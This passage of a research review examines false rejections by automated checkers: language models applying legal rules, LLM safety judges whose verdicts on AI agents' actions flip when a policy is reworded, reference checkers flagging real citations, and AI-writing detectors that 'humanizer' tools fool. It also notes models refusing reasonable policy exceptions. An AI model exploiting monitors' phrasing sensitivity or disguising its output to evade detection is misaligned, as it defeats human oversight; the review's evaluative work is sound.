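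GPT-5 reached the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges reached it 52% of the time. The judges seem to have disliked the limit on damages. Only 31% of them applied Kansas law, although 46% should have according to the designers' answers. This gap was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's looser standard, which gave the judges more room to reach the result they thought fair.

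These scores don't show that GPT-5 understood the law better. Posner and Saran doubt that the designers' answer for South Dakota is the only correct one, because the standard lists several considerations and allows a court to choose a state other than the one where the parties live. One judge pointed out that the car was rented in Kansas and that the passenger was treated in a hospital there. If that reading is legitimate, the judges who chose it made no error, and GPT-5 picked one of two defensible answers all 100 times, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse.

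Strictness also varied between models. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's 100%, while GPT-4o reached 90% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where both people lived, which was the expected answer in South Dakota but contradicted the clear wording of Wyoming's rule. The newest models in the comparison never ignored clear wording.

Sometimes the law itself tells a court to weigh the circumstances, as it often does in sentencing. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two bad alternatives, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances and one that argued from grounds with no legal support. The researchers recorded which of the three each model's outcome was closest to.

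On 128 test cases, GPT-5.6 came closest to the real judgment in 120, to the rigid one in 7 and to the unsupported one in 1. Four commercial models missed the court's judgment a total of 53 times, and 39 of those misses were too rigid. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, missed 58 times, with 39 unsupported outcomes and 19 rigid ones. The best models can evidently weigh circumstances when given the relevant statutes and comparable precedents, as they were here, though they tend to be too strict when they err.

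### Why the results differ

GPT-4o was tested in the first guide dog experiment, in Katz and Zamir's experiments and in the war crimes appeal. It responded to purpose in the first, but in the others it disregarded justice or sympathy when asked to apply the law. Since the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the tasks.

The experiments differ in what they set against a rule's wording. Nunes and colleagues used the rule's own purpose, which they stated next to the rule. In the war crimes appeal, it was the defendant's remorse, which had no bearing on the legal question. In the car accident case, it was the wish to compensate an injured woman in full, which is not the purpose of a rule for choosing between two states' laws. A model that disregards remorse may just be leaving out something the law requires it to leave out, so its decision doesn't show that it would turn away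 a guide dog.

The instructions differed too. People and models in the guide dog experiment only had to say whether someone broke a rule. In the legal experiments, the model was given the role of a judge or explicitly told to follow the law. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, the same models switched from following the rules to ignoring them when the instruction changed. A language model that checks references may likewise reach a different verdict on the Plato reference if it is told to "decide whether a reader could find this source" instead of "apply this policy".

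Finally, the researchers measured different things. An average rating can move with purpose even if the verdict never does. Imagine a model that gives the following ratings for breaking the "no dogs" rule:

| Case | Rating (1 to 7) | Verdict if 5 or more means "broke the rule" |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner with colleagues | 1 | Complied |
| Naughty monkey | 3 | Complied |
| Guide dog | 5 | Broke the rule |
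| Unruly dog | 7 | Broke the rule |

The wording effect is 4 points and the purpose effect is 2, both within the ranges for the original cases. Purpose shifts every rating, and a statistical test would detect it easily. But the verdict matches the wording in all four cases, with one false rejection and one false acceptance. Researchers who recorded only verdicts would conclude that the model is strictly formalist and miss the sensitivity to purpose that appears in its ratings.

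*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) reports that models without special training overwhelmingly refused to make exceptions to stated policies, even where people would have made them, so models are not simply flexible about everyday rules and strict about legal ones. The question here also differs from the one about Derek, because deciding whether someone broke a rule is separate from deciding what to do about it. A waiter might agree that Derek broke the rule and still show him to a table. Automated checkers usually merge the two decisions, so a missing DOI leads straight to rejection.

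None of these experiments changed one feature of the task at a time, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Researchers could easily test it directly by giving one model the guide dog case three times, with a different instruction each time: to apply the sign as written, to decide in line with the owner's purpose, or just to say whether Derek may come in. They could also leave out the sentence that states the purpose, as many real policies do.

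### The same policy in different words

Even if an operator writes the purpose, or an exception for older forms, into the policy, the judge's verdicts could still depend on the policy's wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this on models that read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then label the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. The researchers reworded the policy and kept the agent's behaviour the same.

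A model's verdict can change even if nobody touches the policy, because the same prompt doesn't always get the same answer. The researchers therefore ran each original prompt three times and measured how often pairs of runs disagreed. They subtracted this from the share of verdicts that changed after rewording:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on a rerun

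If 14% of verdicts change after rewording and 5% change on a rerun, the excess flip rate is 9%. A negative figure means that rewording changed fewer verdicts than rerunning did.

Three of the rewrites were meant to preserve the policy's meaning exactly. One changed the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. Another replaced words with synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third moved exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front. Three people checked each rewrite for changes to six features, including the policy's scope, exceptions and risk tolerance, and the researchers used it only if all three found none.

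| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Changes on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

The middle three columns give excess flip rates. Weng and colleagues report a maximum of 9.1%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 after they moved the exceptions. In 200 cases, that means roughly 28 changed verdicts, about 10 of which would have changed on a rerun anyway. Their results also include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after a change of sentence structure, but that model's figures are less certain because their software often couldn't read its answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, too, moving the exceptions had a larger effect than the other changes.

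This is a problem for anyone who adds exceptions to prevent false rejections. A journal might write "Every reference must have a DOI, unless the work appeared before 2000", or it might put the exception before the rule. An author would read both versions as the same policy, but some of the judges in the experiment might not. Nobody has tested those judges on a policy about references.

The researchers also compared a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. This change of standard moved several times as many verdicts as any of the rewordings, so the figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". The judges clearly respond to the policy's substance, but its phrasing also has some influence.

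Some instability would be understandable in borderline cases, so the researchers also counted changed verdicts in clear cases, which human reviewers had labeled the same way under a strict and a lenient standard. After rewording that kept the meaning, clear cases made up between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts for the four smaller judges. One rewrite moved an exception, which might subtly change which part of a policy stands out. Without that rewrite, the range was 15% to 34%.

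In one of the clear cases, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge wrongly called the refusal unsafe under the original policy and in every rerun. The judge changed its verdict to safe when the researchers moved an unrelated exception, so it was right only by luck.

These shares count every changed verdict, including those that a rerun alone would have changed. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the test, had no excess flips, yet 31% of its changed verdicts after rewording were in clear cases. Its problem may therefore be ordinary randomness instead of sensitivity to phrasing. If so, an operator could reduce it by running each case several times and taking the majority verdict, which wouldn't help a judge that consistently misreads one version of the policy.

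Larger models may therefore be less sensitive to phrasing, though one model isn't enough to establish this. Operators also can't rely on a general ranking of judges. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges on the first policy, but the most sensitive on a second policy with a different structure. The cases on which verdicts changed also tended to differ from judge to judge. Operators would need to test a judge on the policy it will apply.

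### The missing test of older forms

These experiments vary the wording of a rule, its purpose, the legal standard or the sympathy a person deserves. None of them varies the age of the form of compliance, so they can't show whether a model that accepts a DOI would also accept an equally useful Stephanus number.

The guide dog case is only loosely comparable to the citation cases. All four rules in that experiment were prohibitions, and Derek did what was forbidden without causing the harm. A historian who cites a 1930s book omits something required but provides its benefit another way. Accepting that reference takes knowledge as well as interpretation, because the model must have learned that library catalogues and page numbers let readers find a source. A model that applies rules according to their purpose could still reject the Plato reference because it doesn't recognise the number.

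A suitable experiment would use a policy such as "every reference must include a persistent identifier, so that readers can trace it". It would test traceable references in different forms: a DOI, a Stephanus number, a web address from 1999 that still works, and the catalogue details of an old book. Each would have an untraceable counterpart, such as a Stephanus number beyond the end of the dialogue, to show whether a lenient model was checking the references or accepting anything that looked scholarly. Half the prompts would omit the clause about tracing.

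The experiment would also need to separate age from rarity. Stephanus numbers are old but common in classics, while a new identifier could be unfamiliar to almost everyone. If a model rejected both, the cause would more likely be unfamiliarity than age, and explaining the forms in the policy might solve the problem. Content moderation researchers have tried something similar by giving models definitions of reclaimed slurs.

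## Tests of reference checkers on citations known to be real

Nobody has run that experiment on old and new forms of reference, but researchers have tested reference-checking software on references that people had already confirmed as real. These tests measure how often a literal check wrongly flags a real reference. Developers wrote most of the checkers in the past two years to catch references that language models had invented.

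### The five steps of a check

A typical checker extracts the reference list from a paper, parses each entry into fields such as author and title, looks up the work, compares the entry with the result, and labels it. A real reference can fail at any of these steps. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a free program of that name that runs offline on a laptop, so reviewers don't have to upload confidential manuscripts. The paper's illustration uses a reference list that includes a 2000 edition of G. E. M. Anscombe's philosophy book *Intention*.

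The reference checker first has to extract the reference list from a PDF, which records where characters sit on a page but usually not where one reference ends and the next begins. It finds the reference section and rejoins entries split across lines or pages. Spaces can be lost in the process, and parts of a nearby table can end up in the list.

Next, a model tags each word with one of 18 labels, such as author, title, publisher or date. References vary too much in format for fixed rules to do this reliably, but a trained model can also make mistakes. If it labels the "514a" in "Plato, *Republic* 514a" as part of the title, the program will search for a work that doesn't exist.

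Anscombe's book should pass the first two steps but probably not the third. By default, HalluCiteChecker searches the ACL Anthology (computational linguistics), DBLP (computer science) and arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science). None of these is likely to include a philosophy book. Users can add other databases, and some checkers search more widely by default. The checker in Abbonato's *CheckIfExist* (2026) queries Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, an open index of research, but Abbonato warns that Crossref may lack regional journals and older publications.

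HalluCiteChecker then compares titles only, because authors often abbreviate names and journals, and many references have no DOI. Like CheckIfExist, it counts the characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)

A match requires a similarity of at least 0.9. The title *Intention* has nine letters, so a single typing error lowers the score to 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89, and the checker counts the book as missing even if it is in a database.

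CheckIfExist can also fail when it compares authors. It treats a capitalised word as a possible invented author if the word isn't part of the title, the journal's name or a known author's surname, and it deducts 10 to 20 points out of 100 for each such word. As described, this rule would penalise "London" and "Faber" in a reference to a 1930s book. When the first search is unconvincing, the program queries all three databases and, according to the published pseudocode, marks an author as suspect unless all three list them. If one database has no record of the book, the program would mark every real author as suspect. The working program may handle these cases better than its description implies.

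Finally, the checker has to label the result. "Not found" can mean that every search finished without a match, or that a database was down or refused the request. *citecheck* (Lee, 2026) describes a program that records "not checked" separately from "unresolved". The program also allows for a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article being versions of one work, and leaves doubtful conflicts between them for a person to review. Lee has tested that the software runs as intended but hasn't measured its error rate on a large set of references.

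### How 17% became 0.14%

In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, a correction from November 2026, Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey re-examined the references in 50 survey papers about language models. The first version, from January, had reported that 17.0% of the references could not be traced, and had blamed most failures on models that invent identifiers. After a reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of the failures, İlter found that the audit software had caused most of them.

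The first version read the references from PDFs. To find a DOI, it looked for the standard prefix and slash, then took all the letters, digits and certain punctuation marks that followed. This works only if a space or some other character marks the end of the DOI. Where extraction had deleted the space, the program included the words that came next, so 10.1145/3544548.3581340 became a much longer string ending in a web address. That string didn't resolve, and the program recorded the identifier as invented. This happened to 116 of the 154 references it labelled "Broken Links". In another 33, the identifier was cut short.

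For the second version, İlter took the reference lists from the papers' original source files. The lists contained 9,281 references, while the first version had extracted only 5,514 strings. İlter then traced what had happened to the 939 supposed phantoms.

| What the "phantom" was | Number |
|---|---|
| A real work, confirmed automatically | 652 |
| A real work with a wrong identifier, a source such as a web page, or a reference with an incomplete lookup | 42 |
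| A doubtful reference that hand review found not to be fabricated | 37 |
| No matching reference in the paper, probably a piece of a table, a caption or a broken line | 208 |

None of the phantoms that İlter could trace was a fabrication. The first version also missed every fabrication that the second version found. Nine of these were in papers from which the first version had extracted no references.

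Because a failed lookup proves nothing, the new audit labels a reference "not found" only if every search finished, and "not checked" if any search failed. Even a completed search is weak evidence of fabrication. The automatic stage flagged 49 references because it couldn't find them or their identifier led to a different work, and only five were fabricated. Eight more fabrications were among 277 partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real works. İlter therefore reviewed the 326 doubtful references with help from the AI model Claude. They included 19 real works missing from the databases the software had searched, and 79 blog posts, technical reports, theses and similar sources.

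That left 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references, or 0.14%. The rate would rise to only 0.19% if the four cases that İlter couldn't resolve were fabrications too. No second person checked the verdicts independently.

Nine of the 13 citations combine details of real publications into one that doesn't exist, and two of these have a correct arXiv identifier. One cites *Self-Refine*, a real paper from 2023, with the correct identifier but invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only tests whether the identifier resolves will accept it. Two real works failed the DOI lookup because the Association for Computing Machinery displays identifiers beginning with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs but never registered them. The invented article by Josiah Carberry has a DOI with the same prefix, which does resolve.

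The surveys date from September 2025 to January 2026 and cover a new field, so most of the works they cite are probably recent. Markers can evidently fail on recent references too, but these results don't measure how much an older form adds to the problem.

### Five checkers and 71 real references

İlter's first audit used custom software, which might have had unusual faults. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five publicly available checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems in the other 33.

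| Checker | Real references flagged (of 71) | Problematic references caught (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 (28%) | 18 (55%) |
| Hallucinator | 28 (39%) | 29 (88%) |
| CheckIfExist | 34 (48%) | 31 (94%) |
| RefChecker | 36 (51%) | 32 (97%) |
| HalRef | 53 (75%) | 24 (73%) |

Every checker wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real references. HalRef flagged real and problematic references at almost the same rate, so its flags were useless for telling them apart. That may be because it expects the page layout of computational linguistics conferences. Among the other four, those that caught more problematic references also rejected more real ones, which suggests they differ largely in how strict they are.

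The sample is small, so HalluCiteChecker's false rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 40%, and that range doesn't account for all the references coming from three documents. "Problematic" is a broad category that includes real works with the wrong authors or DOI. Badalova and Mayr point out that detectors of AI-written prose can't replace reference checkers because they don't check whether a reference exists.

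Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, informally tested a reference checker on 100 references from two academic search tools. The checker flagged seven as particularly suspicious, and all seven were real. The three worst cases from one of the tools had no DOI, so the checker had to rely on their titles.

### Tidy records and untidy reference lists

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. The first test used 3,586 real references from official bibliographic records and 2,500 fakes made by altering real ones. The second used 2,889 real references and 467 false ones collected from manuscripts and scholarly websites. The table gives the share of real references that each system rejected in each test, and the share of false ones that it caught in the second.

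| System | Real references rejected, official records | Real references rejected, collected | False references caught, collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% | 78% |
| GPTZero, a commercial service | 17% | 47% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% | 75% |
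| CiteAudit's own system | 4% | 5% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 accepted every real reference from the official records but rejected almost half of the collected real references. Anyone who had tested it only on the official records would have thought it safe for honest authors. Shi and colleagues argue that their two tests agree, but their statistical comparison covers only how often GPTZero caught fakes. GPTZero's error rate on real references nearly tripled between the two tests.

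The system that Shi and colleagues built did best. It searches the web and then scholarly sites before it rejects a reference, but it also had an advantage because its builders designed the test. For each of the first four models in the table, the shares of real references rejected in the two tests agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. Separate samples of this size would usually differ by more, and four such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance, so the exact figures need confirmation.

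Giving a language model access to databases can make it reject more real references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers mainly on machine learning references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 12.7% of the real ones when it worked from memory and 43.1% when it was allowed up to five lookups per reference. Models with lookups tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, but databases overlap only partly, so a real paper is often missing from one of them.

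Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if all the databases lack it or if a record contradicts it. If just one database lacks it, they recommend that a person look at it. They also tried a two-stage check, in which a rule-based program settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the check rejected 3.7% of real references and caught 99% of fakes. They describe these figures as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test.

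### Why most flags are wrong

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate as well as on the checker. If π is the base rate, d is the share of fabrications that the checker catches and f is the share of real references that it rejects, then

share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Take 10,000 references with İlter's base rate of 0.144%, and give them to HalluCiteChecker with the error rates from Badalova and Mayr's test.

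| | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 14.4 | 18/33 | about 8 |
| Real references | 9,985.6 | 20/71 | about 2,813 |

About 8 of some 2,800 flags are fabrications, or one in 360. Another six or seven fabrications go undetected.

Combining the two studies is only illustrative, because the base rate comes from İlter's surveys about language models and the error rates come from three other documents, whose problematic references weren't all fabrications. HalluCiteChecker might do better on those surveys, since its databases specialise in that field.

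A better checker's flags are more likely to be right, but not likely enough to trust. With the error rates of CiteAudit's own system, about 14 of 530 flagged references would be fabrications. For half its flags to be right, a checker that caught every fabrication could reject no more than about one in 690 real references. None of the checkers in these tests comes close to that rate on references that authors actually wrote. Flags are more likely to be right where fabrication is more common. Kim and colleagues assume a base rate of 2% for conference submissions, at which about 16% of the flags from their best independent checker would be correct.

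An editor might pay more attention to papers with several flags. According to *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), mistaken flags rarely come one after another. İlter's fabrications clustered, with 11 of the 13 in two papers. But mistaken flags also cluster when they have a common cause. A classicist's reference list could produce 40 flags in a row if the checker doesn't recognise the form of reference used throughout.

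### A baseline from before chatbots

Researchers can estimate how common fabrication is without judging each reference. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian, tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their first search left 4.9% unmatched. Removing entries that didn't appear to be academic works reduced this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again more carefully reduced it to 1.54%. They then searched for the remaining references in Google Scholar.

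At this last stage, they also accepted a work without a record of its own if several papers had cited it under the same title. This gives old and obscure works another way to pass. But this test may become less reliable, because Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of non-existent works that Google Scholar lists only because papers cite them.

Some references still matched nothing. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the researchers treat it as the method's ordinary error rate and count only the later excess as hallucinated. If 1.0% of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.4% do now, the estimated hallucination rate is 0.4%, and five out of seven unmatched references are still ordinary failures. The method corrects the total but doesn't show which references are real, so it can't clear an individual author.

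By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. Subtracting the baseline removes false rejections only if their rate stays the same. If authors began to cite more unindexed works, perhaps because chatbots helped them find sources in other languages, the excess would include real references. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail to find real works from niche venues, which they call false negatives, and that it covers fields poorly when their references omit titles.

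Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, established a baseline by hand from the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences, where the vast majority of references had no DOI or arXiv identifier. Their software flagged every reference without a perfect match, usually five to ten per paper. The causes included citations of earlier preprint versions and of papers from USENIX, a computing association whose publications the databases don't hold consistently.

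Bienz and colleagues then searched for each flagged work and, if necessary, checked the pages where it should have appeared. They found no fabricated references in the 2021 proceedings, so every flag from that year was on a real work. In the 2025 proceedings they found 38 non-existent or reworded titles in 13 of 353 papers. At five to ten flags per paper, checking all 353 papers would mean looking up roughly 1,800 to 3,500 references by hand.

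Looking up the cited pages gives much stronger evidence that a reference is fake than a failed search does. Retraction Watch reported that Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian, couldn't find two references cited in a Springer Nature article. She opened the journal issues that should have contained them and found different articles there. A check of the full list then showed that 12 of the 14 references didn't exist.

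### Old books, other languages and new papers

No published test appears to give separate error rates for older works, works in languages other than English, books, archival documents, legal cases or classical texts. This gap is more serious because of how researchers choose their test references. Kim and colleagues took most of their real references from papers at machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, and required each title to appear in at least two databases. Shi and colleagues classed a collected reference as correct only if its details matched authoritative scholarly records.

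Neither test could count a 1930s book as a real reference if no database listed it. The second test might even count the book as a fake and its rejection as correct. The published false rejection rates therefore probably understate the problem for historians and classicists.

Even among the recent papers that Kim and colleagues used, only 46% of the real references had a DOI. A checker that required one would have rejected more than half of them.

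Kim and colleagues' only comparison by year covers new papers. GPT-5.1, working from memory, rejected 41.1% of real references from their main set and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025. Many models seem to flag whatever they don't recognise, including papers that appeared after their training data ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have more recent training data, rejected only 12.0% and 7.3% of the newer references. They may be better at judging unfamiliar works, or they may have seen these ones already. A model that rejects an unfamiliar paper from last year would presumably also reject an obscure book from the 1930s, but nobody has measured this.

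### What a flag can cost an author

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, explained the penalties for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. The penalties require "incontrovertible evidence", and one of Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, is hallucinated references. A penalized author can't submit to arXiv for a year. After that, as Tay explains, arXiv will take the author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

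A "not found" label is far from incontrovertible evidence, since 44 of the 49 candidates from İlter's automatic stage weren't fabrications. How well the standard protects authors therefore depends on the checks that follow the first flag. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv identifies suspect papers with a detection algorithm and also takes complaints from readers. Someone must then check these papers, but Gault (2026) reports that submissions have doubled in two years and moderators are struggling to keep up.

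There is also pressure to screen more papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past arXiv's moderators. Integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) warn that enforcing the rule at scale may be impossible. ICLR, a machine learning conference, has run an automated checker on its 2026 submissions. Kim and colleagues note that the conference rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without a full review and reported a significant rate of false positives.

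Sakai and colleagues suggest that authors can answer a mistaken flag by sending documents to justify the reference. A computer scientist can usually do that with a link, but a historian may have to photograph the title page of every old book on the list.

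## Tests of AI-writing detectors on work written before chatbots

Universities also require students to do their own work, so that grades reflect what each student can do. Examiners usually can't tell from the page who wrote an essay, so many institutions use AI-writing detectors, which estimate from the prose alone whether a language model wrote it. In this report's terms, the marker is a set of statistical features, and an essay passes if its features resemble those of human writing.

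One common feature is perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises a language model. The model goes through the text and gives each word a probability p, based on the words before it. Then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Language models tend to write predictable prose, so low perplexity is some evidence that a model wrote a text. But people write predictable prose too, especially in a second language or in a field with standard phrases.

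To measure false rejections, researchers need texts that people certainly wrote themselves. Texts written before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 are ideal because hardly anyone used a language model to write essays then. If a detector flags one of these texts, the flag is almost certainly a false rejection, and nobody has to investigate the author.

### The 61% figure

The best-known result comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell 2026) describes in detail. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. They unanimously flagged 18 essays, and at least one detector flagged 89.

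The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the others. After Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the essays, the average rate at which the detectors labeled them AI-written fell to 11.6%.

Those detectors are now more than three years old, but people still quote the figure as if it were current. Goldbach (2026) cites it in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* as evidence that detectors fail, and sells software for documenting the writing process instead. There was already contrary evidence by 2024. Schnell describes a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found no disadvantage for non-native writers.

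### Thirteen detectors on the same manuscripts

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on 104,752 manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. The manuscripts were written by non-native speakers and revised by editors at Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. The researchers could therefore test the detectors on each manuscript before and after editing.

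| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Four simple measures of how predictable the words are | 99.8–100% | 99.9–100% |
| RoBERTa, trained on text from GPT-2 | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR, trained to withstand paraphrasing | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE, trained on text from many models | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope, DiVeye and DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2–0.6% | 0.3–0.6% |
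| Binoculars, which compares two models' probabilities | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Every flag in the table is a false rejection. Another table in the paper gives different rates for some detectors, such as 75.8% for RADAR, but the range is just as wide. Editing by a person made MAGE less likely to flag a manuscript and LastDE+ more likely to flag it, although the author was the same.

The highest rates partly reflect where the researchers put the cut-off. They converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the detector that uses the average log-probability L, the conversion was

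score = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(L + 5)))

The score exceeds 0.5 whenever L is above −5, or when perplexity is below about 148 if the logarithms are natural. The manuscripts' average score of 0.98 corresponds to a perplexity of only about 20, so a cut-off at 148 was bound to flag nearly all of them. A lower cut-off would have cleared many more manuscripts but missed more AI text.

The lowest rates also warrant caution, because the study included no AI-written text and a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 0% too.

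OpenAI released the RoBERTa detector in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) also relies on a GPT-2 detector from 2019. Autistic students may well face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged, but an experiment with that detector can't show this for the products universities use now.

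### Pangram and GPTZero

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested commercial detectors, which Park and colleagues did not. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, they ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. At a threshold of 0.50, neither detector flagged any abstract. A detector that wrongly flags up to about 1% of such abstracts could easily flag none in a sample of this size.

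The researchers also had GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose language model, judge the same abstracts, and it flagged 46.7% of them as AI-written. A lecturer who asks a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay may get a similarly unreliable answer.

Old abstracts may be an easy test, because they have been public for a decade and developers may have used them as examples of human writing. Admissions essays, by contrast, are private. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran both detectors on the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant wrote at least five essays, and the table shows the share of applicants who had at least one flagged.

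| Year | GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | Pangram: "AI" | Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 17.4% | 47.1% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 45.9% | 63.0% |

The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so Isley and colleagues treated the first three years as free of AI. They found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. The detectors that Liang and colleagues tested had often wrongly flagged such writers.

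Pangram's "mixed" label means that a text contains both human and AI writing. The programme has banned all use of generative AI since 2023, so an admissions officer might reasonably count "mixed" as a violation. Doing so with the 2022 essays would have meant accusing about one honest applicant in eight instead of one in 200.

Small error rates also add up over many essays. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 0.1% of individual essays from 2020 and 2021. If errors are independent, a student who hands in 40 essays during a degree has about a 4% chance (1 − 0.999⁴⁰) of at least one false flag. As with reference checkers, the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which here is the share of checked essays that are AI-written.

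Leaving headers and essay questions in the files can raise the rate of false flags further. Isley and colleagues removed both before their final test, which changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A university that uploads files without removing this text might get many flags unrelated to the students' prose.

These results don't support the claim that AI detectors in general mistake human writing for AI. Some methods do so almost always, and two commercial products did so rarely when researchers counted only their firmest label. But no detector can be perfect if the same text could have come from either a person or a model. Schnell gives the standard formula for the lowest possible average error when both sources are equally common:

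lowest error = (1 − V) / 2

Here V is the total variation distance, which is 0 if people and models produce the same texts equally often and 1 if their texts never overlap. At V = 0.9, even an ideal detector is wrong 5% of the time. Developers can still choose which errors to make, and commercial developers would generally rather miss AI text than falsely accuse people.

A detector that rarely rejects human writing can still be easy to fool. Karr and colleagues had a model rewrite the older abstracts or compose new ones, then ran the results through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text. Pangram and GPTZero missed at least 96% of the disguised abstracts.

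### Flags on newer writing

Karr and colleagues also tested 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, but nobody knows which authors had used AI, so these flags can't be counted as errors or successes. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology abstracts. It flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so theological prose alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Theologians may use AI more, or their style may have changed. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up its habits, as The Floating Continent's *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026) suggests.

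The rate at which a detector flagged writing before ChatGPT can serve as a baseline for a whole group, as the earlier rate did for unmatched references. In 2025 GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. There was no such gap before ChatGPT, which suggests that international applicants do use AI more, provided that the detector's error rate hasn't changed.

In Park and colleagues' data, MAGE's flag rate on unedited manuscripts fell from 21.9% before 2023 to 10.1% afterwards, while RoBERTa's rose from 92.7% to 96.4%. Both rates should have risen if more AI use were the only change. Researchers could get a new sample free of AI text by collecting essays that people write under supervision.

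It is also unclear what should count as an error. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of the older abstracts, and Pangram then flagged 64.4% of them and GPTZero 37.6%. The research was still the authors' own. A university that allows AI to polish language would call these false rejections, while one that bans it would call them correct. (The prompt asked for rewriting, which goes further than fixing grammar.)

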